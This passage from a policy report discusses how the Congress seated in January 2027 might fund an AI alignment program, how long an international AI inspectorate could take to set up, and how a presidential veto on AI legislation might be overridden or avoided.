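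An international inspectorate would also take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. At that pace, a body proposed in January 2027 would open in August 2030. The nuclear precedent is a poor match for the order of events, though, because the agency existed for 11 years before countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The protection of the ozone layer is a better match, since countries signed a general convention in 1985 and agreed on limits two years later.

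National law could move faster than any of these bodies.

Research and enforcement compete more for political attention than for money. Inspecting data centers would cost little compared with a megaproject, but a government that has just announced billions for alignment could tell voters that it had dealt with the danger. A law could prevent this by keeping limits on AI in force until the program's tests met agreed standards.

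### What the new Congress could pay for

The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could win their votes, and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republicans who already want action.

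A presidential veto is a much higher barrier. Overriding one takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. After the election, Trump said, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026).

Wiblin would get around the veto by putting money for CAISSI into a bill the president can hardly refuse, such as one that keeps the government open. The annual defense bill is another possibility, but it mainly authorizes spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately. He also sees bipartisan support for protecting model weights from theft, tightening controls on chip exports to China, and perhaps protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents.

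Nothing on this list is an alignment program. A $24 billion program spread over six years would cost $4 billion a year, 200 times the $20 million a year that the House science committee's bill would authorize for CAISSI. Congress would have to name alignment in the spending bill to ensure that any of the money went to it.

Trump is probably more likely to sign a bill that funds research than one that limits AI development. He opposes slowing AI, but his administration is already paying for AI research through the Genesis Mission. Congress could therefore fund a program without the slowdown that would give it time to work.

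Wiblin expects that overcoming a veto would take another event at least as shocking as the July hacks, and he wants people to draft legislation before then. Advocates of an alignment program could do the same by preparing a list of research teams, contracts for rented computing and the text of a statute, which might save several months. But an angry Congress might be less interested in research than in a ban, and Wiblin guesses that the slogan would be "ban superintelligence."
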